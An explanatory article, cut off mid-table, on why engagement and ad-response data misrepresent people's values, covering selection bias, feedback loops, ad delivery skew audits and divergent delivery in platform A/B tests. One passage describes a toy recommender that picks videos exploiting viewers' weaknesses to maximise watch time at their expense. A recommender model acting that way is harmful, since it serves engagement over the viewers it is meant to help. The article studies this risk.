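# Learning human values from data shaped by recommendation and advertising systems

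## What does learning values from platform data involve?

Value learning means inferring what people want or care about from data, so that an AI system can act on it. The main alternative is to write people's wants into the software by hand. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) consider this close to impossible. "Values" has a broad sense here. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines them as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which covers a taste for jazz as well as a wish to be well informed.

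People can state their preferences, for instance by rating a film, or reveal them through what they do. Online platforms collect both kinds of evidence, but Stray and colleagues note that records of behaviour outnumber survey answers and paid raters' labels by many orders of magnitude. Researchers call this recorded behaviour "engagement", which includes clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Engagement data are implicit feedback when a system treats them as a sign of approval, although nobody asked the person for a judgement. According to Gorman and Armstrong, Netflix began with customers' ratings of DVDs, found behaviour more useful for its business, and built its recommendations on engagement and later on whether customers stayed.

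Unlike responses to a survey of randomly chosen people, clicks on a platform depend on what a system chose to show each person. People can't click on items they were never shown, so click data reflects both their preferences and the platform's choices.

### From choices to scores

The standard tool for turning choices into values is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden score, r, and sets the probability that a person prefers option a to option b at

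P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) minus r(b). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Learning means inferring the scores from people's choices. If 75 people in 100 choose a over b, the difference that best explains their choices is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With many options, a computer adjusts all the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The reward models that guide chatbot training are also usually based on this model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its scores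 as latent strengths that people's observed preferences reflect with some noise.

The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) lists among them that each option has one fixed true value, which leaves no room for people who want different things. The formula also requires odds to multiply across comparisons. If people prefer a to b by odds of 2 to 1, and b to c by 2 to 1, they must prefer a to c by 4 to 1. Real choices may not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, fitting the model yields the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data, so frequently compared pairs affect the scores most. Even when the model is correct, their guarantee of recovering the true preferences covers only pairs that somebody compared, so whoever selects the pairs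 influences the result.

A further assumption concerns what the person saw. For a choice from a set C of options, the general version of the formula is

P(a chosen from C) = e^r(a) / (sum of e^r(c) over every option c in C)

and every option in the sum counts as one that the person considered and could have taken. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the case of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. Her real choice set had one member, so her purchase carries no information about which packet she would prefer. A robot that assumes she weighed up both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the authors' simulations on small grid worlds, a wrong choice set usually did no harm, with a median loss of zero.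 The occasional losses were large, and the largest came when the best option was missing from the person's real set, the robot assumed it was there, and the person also had options unknown to the robot.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyzes the options a person is shown as if they were treatments in a medical trial. Two of its conditions matter especially for platform data because a ranking system makes them harder to meet: nothing unrecorded may influence both which options a person is shown and which they prefer, and every relevant combination must have had some chance of appearing.

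### How platforms choose what to show

An exposure is one instance of a platform showing an item to a person. The logging policy is the rule the platform used to choose what to show while it was collecting the records.

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because it has published much of the code behind its feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version assembles the "For You" timeline. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts suggested by models of users' interests. Machine-learning models then rank the posts by predicting how the user would engage with each one. Filters before and after ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or marked as unsafe, and a final stage mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

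The ranking score is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. In the description X released with its code in May 2026, these include the probabilities that the user will like, reply to, repost or linger on a post, and the probabilities of a block, mute or report, which lower the score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from the 2023 code as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5.0.

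Such a change can reorder a feed even when users' tastes stay the same. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another has chances of 0.5% and 40%. Counting only these two actions, the first post scores 0.32 and the second 0.27 under the 2023 weights. If the reply weight is 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, the scores become 0.15 and 0.23, and the second post moves ahead. Li and Gao therefore distinguish the prediction of how users will react from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

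Outsiders can only partly reconstruct a platform's logging policy, even when the platform releases code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect.

In an advertising system, advertisers pay for exposure. When a page loads, an automated auction picks the ads. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a basic version for search pages, in which the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted probability of a click. A bid of $2.00 on an ad with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents, so it loses to a bid of $0.50 on an ad with a 5% chance, which is worth 2.5 cents. Auctions in actual use include other factors. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids,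 campaign goals and a quality score. The advertiser's goal also affects who receives the ad. According to *Bidding overview*, Meta's guide for advertisers on Facebook, if an advertiser wants people to install an app, Facebook delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install it. A person therefore sees the ad partly because of how the system predicts they will respond.

### One record, from screen to log

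Four things have to happen before a platform logs that a user liked a clip.

A platform's data depends on what the platform chose to show. *Recommendations as treatments*, by Joachims, London and colleagues, explains how this can distort averages, using an imagined streaming service whose recommendations favour superhero films. Its records hold many responses to those films and few to Scandinavian thrillers. An analyst who used the records to compare new recommendation rules could conclude that rules favouring superhero films are better, simply because the log contains more of those films. That analyst would also miss viewers who enjoy superhero films well enough but would much rather have had a thriller.

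The person must then notice the item. Research on web search models this step with the examination hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as stated in *Eliminating Search Intent Bias in Learning to Rank* (2020), a user clicks a result only if they examined it and it was relevant. In the simplest version, the probability of a click is the probability of examination times the probability of relevance. Suppose users notice the top place in a list 80% of the time and the fifth place 20% of the time. An item that appeals to 10% of those who notice it will get clicks from 8% of users in the top place, while an item that appeals to 30% will get clicks from only 6% in fifth place. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) warns against relying on raw click rates for this reason. It adds that the effect of position varies with the kind of information people are looking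 for, so one fixed correction for each place in the list may not be enough.

People's reasons for acting on a platform can have little to do with what they care about. Stray and colleagues observe that if older users read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate their satisfaction. Gorman and Armstrong make the more general point that different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behaviour, so inferring what someone values from their behaviour requires assumptions about how people err.

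They also built a toy video recommender to show how more engagement can go with less value for viewers. Some features of each video matched a viewer's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited the viewer's weaknesses. A system with full knowledge of the viewer chose whichever video the viewer was most likely to finish, and viewers finished about 77% of its choices. They finished about 46% when a system chose the video they would like best. On a scale where zero is the value of whatever else the viewer might have done with the time, the first system scored about −2.4 and the second about +3. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure any real platform.

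Last, the platform logged the act. Logs of implicit feedback often contain only the positive responses. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that a missing entry can then mean either that the item did not interest the person or that the person never knew of it. A log may also omit where the item appeared on the screen, or which fact about the user led the system to pick it.

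### A log that reverses the true order

The first of those steps can reverse a conclusion by itself, even when people notice everything, respond sincerely and every response is logged. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 500 of type 1 and 500 of type 2. If all of them saw clip A, 20% of type 1 and 50% of type 2 would like it, or 35% overall. If all of them saw clip B, 40% of each type would like it, so B is more widely liked. But the platform shows A to 50 people of type 1 and 450 of type 2, and shows B to a random 500.

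| | Viewers of type 1 | Viewers of type 2 | Likes in the log | Like rate in the log | Like rate if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 50 | 450 | 10 + 225 = 235 | 47% | 35% |
| Clip B | about 250 | about 250 | 200 | 40% | 40% |

A system that learns from this log will rank A above B. On the logistic scale, with "no like" set at zero, it will give A a score of −0.12 and B a score of −0.41. Data from the whole population would give A a score of −0.62. Collecting more records under the same logging policy would not help, because even a million people would still produce a like rate of 47% for A. That rate is correct for an audience that is nine-tenths type 2, but not for the whole population.

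This is selection bias, which is error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. Researchers who study recommenders sometimes use the term more narrowly. Chen and colleagues apply it only when the bias comes from people choosing which items to rate, and call it exposure bias when people have seen only some of the items.

A person's type is a confounder in the example because it influences both what they see and how they respond. If the log includes each person's type, an analyst can reweight the records to match the population. Without it, the log looks the same as one from a population whose favourite is A. Splitting the records by type would also reveal a disagreement that a single score per clip hides, since people of type 2 do like A more often than B.

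Bottou and colleagues give two real cases of such reversals. In one, a medical study, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to treat. Open surgery did better for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%).

The second case comes from 4,000 result pages of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the system had predicted a high click rate for the top ad, and 6.2% of the time when it had predicted a low one. The relation reversed when the researchers split the pages by the click rate predicted for the second ad itself. The rates were 4.8% and 5.1% where that prediction was low, and 15.6% and 18.1% where it was high. The likely confounder was the user's intention, since people who are shopping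 click more on ads in every position. The researchers did not treat the split figures as final either, because an unknown confounder could reverse them again.

### Five separate problems

The two-clip example isolates one difficulty, but a real log can suffer from several at once.

- Selective exposure occurs when the people who saw an item differ from the people whose values are in question, as with clip A.
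- Unrecorded common causes are confounders missing from the log, such as a shopper's intention, which leave an analyst nothing to split or reweight by.
- Feedback loops arise when a platform retrains its system on behaviour that the system's own earlier choices influenced.
- Behaviour can differ from what people value, so that even a complete and representative record of clicks would describe habits, errors and weaknesses along with wants.
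- Exposure can change values themselves: Li and Gao cite research in which recommendations pulled people's own ratings towards the system's predictions, though Stray and colleagues call the evidence on broader effects such as polarization mixed.

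## How far do advertising systems decide who sees a message?

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience (targeting), and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad (delivery). Delivery can change the audience a great deal. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran several job ads with the same target audience and budget. Facebook delivered the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% men, and the ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% women. Researchers use the term delivery skew for differences like these, which the advertiser did not ask for.

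Delivery skew has drawn attention mainly because it can keep people from seeing ads for jobs and housing. It also matters to anyone who wants to learn people's preferences from how they respond to ads.

### Separating targeting from delivery

Outside auditors can't see a platform's code or predictions, so they buy ads and study the reports that advertisers receive. They can't learn much from a single ad. If 60% of its viewers are men, more men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have outbid it for women. Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and settings. Both ads face the same users and rivals, so if their audiences differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how the platform treats the ads themselves. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and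 Heidemann, 2025) describes this paired design as the only known way for outsiders to isolate the platform's role.

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but it doesn't report race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one group of regions, including Raleigh, and Black voters from another, including Charlotte, so they could infer a viewer's race from the region Facebook reported. For some tests they also used a second list with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake a local difference in tastes for a racial one. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

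### The same instructions, different audiences

The 2019 study cost over $8,500 and covered hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times. In one experiment, the researchers ran the same ad repeatedly, changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The share of men among its viewers fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach and a low-budget ad loses the auctions for them. This kind of skew can arise even if the platform doesn't predict who will like the ad.

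The researchers then kept the budget fixed and varied the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. To find out which part of each ad mattered, they removed everything except the link to a website. The audience was then 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text and headline made little difference, but restoring the image brought back the full skew.

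Ali and colleagues tested job ads for eleven occupations. For each one, they made four ads that pictured a person, varying race and gender, and a fifth that pictured nobody. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 72% white for lumber ads and 75% Black for taxi-driver ads. For housing ads, the estimated share of white viewers ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures apply to their own ads, and that other lumber ads on Facebook may reach different people.

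### Images that people could not see

A platform could produce this skew by showing a new ad to a mixed audience and tracking who clicks, or by predicting from the ad's content who will respond before anyone has seen it. The 2019 experiments suggest the platform used prediction, because the skew was present from the start of each run. When the researchers swapped the images between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads after about six and a half hours, the gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

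The clearest test used images that people could not see. The researchers took five pictures that stereotypically appeal to men and five that stereotypically appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies still contained the image data but looked like white squares on a screen, which the researchers confirmed by sending the ads to themselves. They ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank images at the same time, with identical text, links and bidding.

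Facebook still delivered the transparent copies of the masculine and feminine images to different audiences. When the ads targeted a list of random phone numbers, men made up about 43% of the audience for the masculine images and about 39% for the feminine ones. When the ads targeted all adult users in the United States, the figures were roughly 60% and 45%. The transparent copies reached much the same mix of men and women as the visible originals.

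Viewers could not see the difference between the images, so they could not have reacted to it. Software must therefore have read the image files and predicted who would respond. Such predictions still depend on human behaviour, because platforms use records of how people responded to earlier ads. The experiment can't show how the software classified the images or whether its predictions were accurate. But it indicates that selection can begin before the first viewer responds, so an analyst can't get an unselected sample by keeping only the first hours of a campaign's records.

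### Similar jobs and similar colleges

Facebook could argue that its job ads went to the people best qualified for the work, which matters because US law lets employers prefer candidates who have the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence using ads for pairs of real jobs that require similar qualifications but have different proportions of women in their workforces.

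| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 2% of drivers | Instacart, over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, 19% of all employees | Netflix, 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive; 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers; 62% in jewellery stores |

Each pair of ads ran on Facebook and on LinkedIn, with three separate audiences on each platform. On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached a higher proportion of women in all nine comparisons, and every gap was statistically significant. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine gaps was significant, and it barely passed the threshold.

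The result for LinkedIn is less certain. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewer's county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 43% of views. Some samples were also small. With about 350 views per ad, a gap had to exceed roughly 7 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest skew.

The advertiser's stated goal affected the size of the skew. In these first tests, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed significant skew.

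In 2024 the same team turned to colleges. At that time Meta, Facebook's owner, was applying measures against skew to ads for housing, jobs and credit, but education was outside their scope. Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that were also fairly easy to enter and offered online degrees. They measured skew as

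D = (Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers) − (Black share of the public ad's viewers)

With neutral pictures of a campus or logo, D was positive in all six tests and significant in five. The team then used the colleges' own ads, choosing one with a Black student for each for-profit college and one with a white student for each public college. The skew grew, and for one pair D rose from 0.07 to 0.11. Another test covered private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University.

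### When auditors have to guess race

Only a few US states publish voter records that list race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate race from a person's surname and location using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Imana and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under their assumptions about ad delivery, errors in these estimates make racial skew look smaller than it is.

Suppose an auditor uploads a list of 10,000 people labelled Black and another of 10,000 labelled white, but a fifth of the people on each list belong to the other group. A neutral ad reaches 10% of each group. A second ad reaches 8% of Black users and 12% of white users. With correct labels, 40% of the second ad's viewers would be Black, 10 percentage points below the neutral ad. With the faulty labels, the auditor counts 880 Black viewers and 1,120 white viewers, so the measured Black share is 44% and the gap shrinks to 6 points.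 If the platform had not skewed delivery, the labelling errors would have affected both ads equally, and the auditor would have correctly measured no gap.

Real errors can be much larger. In a sample of North Carolina voters, the method labelled people Black if their estimated probability of being Black was at least 50%, and about 47% of the people it labelled Black were white. The team's correction uses such error rates to estimate how many viewers actually belonged to each group. In simulations, it detected skew that uncorrected tests missed. An auditor who uses the correction needs error rates from a comparable population, and must assume that delivery responds to people's actual race and that the second ad is neutral.

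### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, stopped offering one targeting tool for housing ads and developed the Variance Reduction System. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads. A later Justice Department statement said that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

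The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it calculates the group's share of the ad's views. It also calculates the group's share of all the ad views that the target audience received on Meta in the past 30 days. The variance is

variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |share of past views − share of this ad's views|)

If women received 50% of the audience's past views but 60% of this ad's views, the variance between men and women is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The settlement limits how often the variance may be large. For example, the variance by estimated race must be no more than 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

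Meta reduces variance by multiplying the advertiser's bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win the auction. An ad's total value in the auction is the bid times the estimated chance that the user will act, plus a score for the ad's quality. A machine-learning model uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce variance. The system doesn't receive the user's race or gender directly.

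*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the system. The researchers used six ads for things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They ran the ads in pairs, with one copy as normal and the other with a housing label, which switches the system on. The system generally reduced variance across the 36 pairs. In all 18 pairs measured for racial variance, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

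These variance figures depend on an estimate of the target mix. The researchers could not see Meta's data on past views, so they averaged the audiences that the system itself produced, which partly guarantees a low variance when the system is on. The change in delivery is still clear without that estimate. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without the system, and 43% to 44% Black with it. When the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, which suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction in the areas the settlement did not cover.

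On average, switching the system on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of the six hair-product tests, the audience became more balanced, but the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. The targets count views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give a small ad as much weight as a large one. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations but ran no test ads of its own.

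### Splitting the budget

An advertiser who wants a balanced audience can instead run a campaign for each group, each with its own budget. Imana and colleagues compared this approach with Meta's system. They budgeted $5 each for separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and $20 for a single campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. US advertisers can't do this themselves for housing, job or credit ads, because platforms forbid them to target those ads by race or gender. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for them.

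*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a more recent attempt in a real campaign. A US state agency used Google Search ads to promote a website for people starting or running businesses, and it wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. It set one to get as many clicks as possible and the other to seek "conversions". It counted a conversion when a visitor clicked again on the website.

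Google labels each user as male, female or unknown, and doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group alone. In early 2025, the researchers divided the budget among four campaigns for six weeks, targeting only men, only women, men plus unknown users, and women plus unknown users. The table gives men's share of views by users labeled male or female, with 99% confidence intervals.

| Campaign design | Goal: clicks | Goal: conversions |
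|---|---|---|
| One campaign for everyone | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) |
| Each gender alone | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |
| Each gender plus unknown users | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

Targeting each gender alone brought the clicks campaign closer to balance but skewed the conversions campaign towards men. Including unknown users brought the male share close to 50% in the conversions campaign, but moved it by only 0.3 percentage points in the clicks campaign, well within the margin of error. Men's share of spending in the clicks campaign fell more, from 56.3% to 53.2%.

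Splitting the budget also raised the cost per thousand views. Targeting each gender alone was the most expensive design, and it made women more expensive to reach than men, so equal budgets bought fewer views by women. Including users of unknown gender reduced the overall cost and the gap between women and men. Budget splitting may therefore cost less than Meta's system but more than leaving delivery unadjusted.

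The agency's campaign shows that skew can occur outside a researcher's test, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The clicks and conversions campaigns were not a paired test of different content, and the split campaigns ran in a different season from the original ones. Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate why the clicks campaign favoured men.

### Why delivery becomes skewed

Three causes recur in this research, and they can act together.

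The platform predicts that an ad will be more relevant to some people than to others. The transparent images are the best evidence that these predictions affect who sees the ad.

Competition makes some people more expensive to reach, as in the 2019 budget experiment. It can even lead the system to show an ad more often to the group less interested in it. In an earlier field test by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, cited by Ali and colleagues, women clicked on ads for careers in science and technology at higher rates than men, yet more men saw the ads. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women's higher click rates had made them more expensive to reach.

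Groups can also differ in how interested they really are in an ad. In the state agency's clicks campaign, men clicked on the ad at a higher rate than women, so favouring men would have served the campaign's stated goal. This supports the main reply to the audits, that some skew reflects what people want. Ali and colleagues accept that this may be true of some of their own results. When they advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience for the country music ad was 80% white, while the audience for the hip-hop ad was 13% white. If tastes differ between the groups, those ads reached the people more likely to enjoy the music. Corpus and Koenecke add that when groups really respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers an ad's performance even if the platform's predictions are perfect.

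The paired job ads rule out qualifications as an explanation, but they do not settle this dispute, because women might still be more interested than men in delivering groceries. Past treatment can also shape such interests. For-profit colleges have historically aimed their recruitment at racial minorities, so what a system learns from past responses may partly reflect whom those colleges chose to approach.

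Even when a difference in interest is real, the size of the skew in an ad's audience is a poor measure of it. Suppose two ads each bid $1 per click in a simple auction that ranks ads by bid multiplied by predicted click rate. The first ad has a predicted rate of 2.1% for men and 1.9% for women, and its rival has a rate of 2.0% for everyone. The first ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points produces an audience made up entirely of men. Real auctions include more advertisers and other factors, so the result is usually less extreme, but the ranking can still turn a slight difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad.

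### Reading preferences from ad responses

A value-learning system trained on ad clicks could mistake the effects of ad delivery for people's preferences in more than one way. For example, an advertiser might target 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 100 men and 80 women would click if everyone saw the ad. The platform might instead show it to 900 men and 100 women, choosing the people in each group it predicts are most likely to respond.

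| | Saw the ad | Clicked | Click rate among viewers | Click rate if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900 | 95 | 10.6% | 10% |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 8% |

Men are slightly more interested than women, but an analyst who counts clicks will conclude that men are more than three times as interested, and one who divides clicks by views will conclude that women are nearly three times as interested as men. Dividing by views corrects for how many people in each group saw the ad, but not for which women the platform chose to show it to.

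If an analyst counts women who never saw an ad as having rejected it, the analyst mistakes the platform's prediction about them for their actual preferences. Some of the selection may be unrelated to anyone's tastes. For example, a larger budget can change who sees the ad. The platform can also show two ads in one experiment to different audiences, which makes their click rates harder to compare.

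An analyst would need to know who was eligible to see each ad, who saw it, and how likely each person was to see it. The reports available to advertisers contain mostly totals. These were enough for auditors to detect skew between paired ads, but not to determine why the platform showed an ad to one person rather than another.

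## Can an experiment on an advertising platform show what people respond to?

Experiments normally work even when records have gaps, as advertisers' reports do. If chance decides which of two ads a person sees, the two audiences will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. In the A/B tests that Meta and Google offer advertisers, chance decides only which ad a person is eligible to see. The platform still chooses which eligible people see it, so the two audiences may differ.

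### How two random groups become two different audiences

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain how Meta runs an A/B test:

1. Meta combines each user's ID with a random number created for the test, scrambles the result, and uses it to place the user in group A or group B. At this point the groups differ only by chance.
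2. Both ads enter Meta's usual auctions. If ad A wins an auction for someone in group B, Meta withholds it and shows that person the next-best ad.
3. Within group A, Meta's models predict who will respond to ad A, and those people are more likely to see it. Within group B, the models make separate predictions for ad B.
4. Meta compares the ads using only the clicks or purchases that it can trace to someone having seen one of them.

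The random split produces two similar groups, but Meta can then use its predictions to show ads to a different kind of person in each. Researchers call this divergent delivery. The same process causes the delivery skew that Ali and colleagues measured, but here it undermines an experiment.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about attractive gardens against one about saving water. The platform might show the water ad mostly to people who comment on nature photos, and the garden ad mostly to people who post about crafts. If the water ad does better, the landscaper can't tell whether its message is more persuasive or whether nature lovers would have liked any of the firm's ads.

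Braun and Schwartz ran into this problem in 2018 when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Over three weeks, Meta showed 14 ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% for ads that showed a male patrol officer. The gap was modest, and the researchers could have reweighted the results if gender had been the only difference between the audiences. But Meta chooses who sees each ad using far more information than it reports to advertisers, so the researchers could not correct for every difference.

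### How the weaker ad can win

Divergent delivery can reverse the result of a test. Braun and Schwartz imagine two types of people, Poets and Quants, and two ads, Words and Numbers. In the table, an ad's effect is the number of extra sign-ups it causes per 1,000 people who see it, a unit added here for illustration.

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among viewers | Effect in the test |
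|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

Both types respond more to Words than to Numbers, but Numbers wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more than the other type to either ad. In the earlier example of the two clips, the two types of viewer at least had different favourites.

An ad's overall effect is an average weighted by the mix of people:

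effect = (share of Poets × effect on Poets) + (share of Quants × effect on Quants)

An analyst can use this formula to calculate three different quantities, depending on whose shares go into it.

- **The effect of content on everyone** uses the mix in the whole population. If 40% of people are Quants, Words leads by 19.6 to 16.4.
- **The effect of content on the audience reached** uses the mix of people the platform selects, but keeps it the same for both ads. If 57% of them are Quants, Words leads by 22.8 to 20.0.
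- **The joint effect of content and delivery** uses each ad's own audience. Numbers leads by 23.5 to 20.0.

An ordinary A/B test on an advertising platform measures the combined effect of an ad's content and the platform's selection of who sees it. Value learning requires the effect of the content on the whole population whose values the system is supposed to learn. The effect on the people who saw the ad is an adequate substitute only if those who didn't see it would have responded in much the same way.

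Braun and Schwartz measure divergence as the odds that a viewer of the Words ad is a Poet, divided by the same odds for the Numbers ad. The ratio is 1 when both ads reach the same mix of people, and about 3.9 in this example. A reversal like this requires two ads of similar strength, types of people who differ widely in how readily they respond, and a weaker ad that reaches more of the responsive type. In their simulations, divergent delivery did no harm when everyone responded alike.

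A test can make a reversal more likely. In an ordinary campaign, the platform might stop showing Numbers once it predicted that Words would do better with everyone. In a test, it has to keep showing both, so it looks for the people most likely to respond to Numbers, the Quants.

### Withholding the ad at the last moment

A lift test measures the effect of showing an ad compared with not showing it. Meta randomly divides users into a test group and a control group, then runs the same delivery process for both. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad. The same predictions therefore affect both groups, so a difference in purchases beyond chance must come from the campaign. Meta counts all purchases in both groups, including those it can't trace to an ad.

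Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for this kind of control group. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 US experiments at Facebook to check methods that rely on matching or regression instead of randomization. These methods overestimated the effect of the ads, and in half the studies their estimates of the percentage increase in purchases were off by a factor of three.

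A lift test gives a sound estimate of one ad's effect on the audience that ad reaches. Braun and Schwartz point out that it doesn't make two ads comparable. Separate lift tests of Words and Numbers would correctly estimate their effects as 20 and 24, but the gap would still reflect differences between their audiences. Using a charity's ad as the control has the same weakness, because the platform selects an audience for that ad too.

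Assigning ads by geographical district, a workaround mentioned in *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, also solves only part of the problem. Researchers can fairly compare all the residents of districts that got a campaign with all the residents of districts that didn't. But if they run a different ad in each set of districts, the platform can still pick different kinds of people to see each one.

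### Audience balance in Meta's records

Advertisers can check only whether the audiences in a test had similar ages and genders. Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to compare audiences on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age group, phone system, number of friends and recent logins. They also compared users' "embeddings", lists of 72 numbers that Meta's models use to summarize each user. According to the researchers, an embedding contains the vast majority of the information about a user that matters for ad targeting.

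They expressed each gap between two audiences as a standardized difference:

standardized difference = (average in one group − average in the other) / typical spread within the groups

The researchers treated differences larger than 0.2, in either direction, as meaningful. Only 0.16% of the differences in 3,204 lift tests from spring 2025 were that large, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

The content of the ads did not cause all of the imbalance behind the 22% figure, because many of the A/B tests deliberately used different target audiences, budgets or goals for the two ads. Some tests were also small. The researchers worked from a 10% sample and required only 30 sampled views per ad. With 30 views per ad, chance alone would produce a difference above 0.2 more than 40% of the time. The proportion of statistically significant differences is less sensitive to small samples. Chance should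 make about 5% of differences significant, and the researchers found about 5% in the lift tests but 25% in the A/B tests.

Burtch and colleagues then narrowed the sample to 46,912 A/B tests in which both ads had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding rules. The table compares these tests with all the tests in which the two ads shared a goal.

| Goal | Differences above 0.2 when only the goal had to match | Differences above 0.2 when all four settings matched | Tests with all four matched |
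|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12.1% | 5.1% | 612 |
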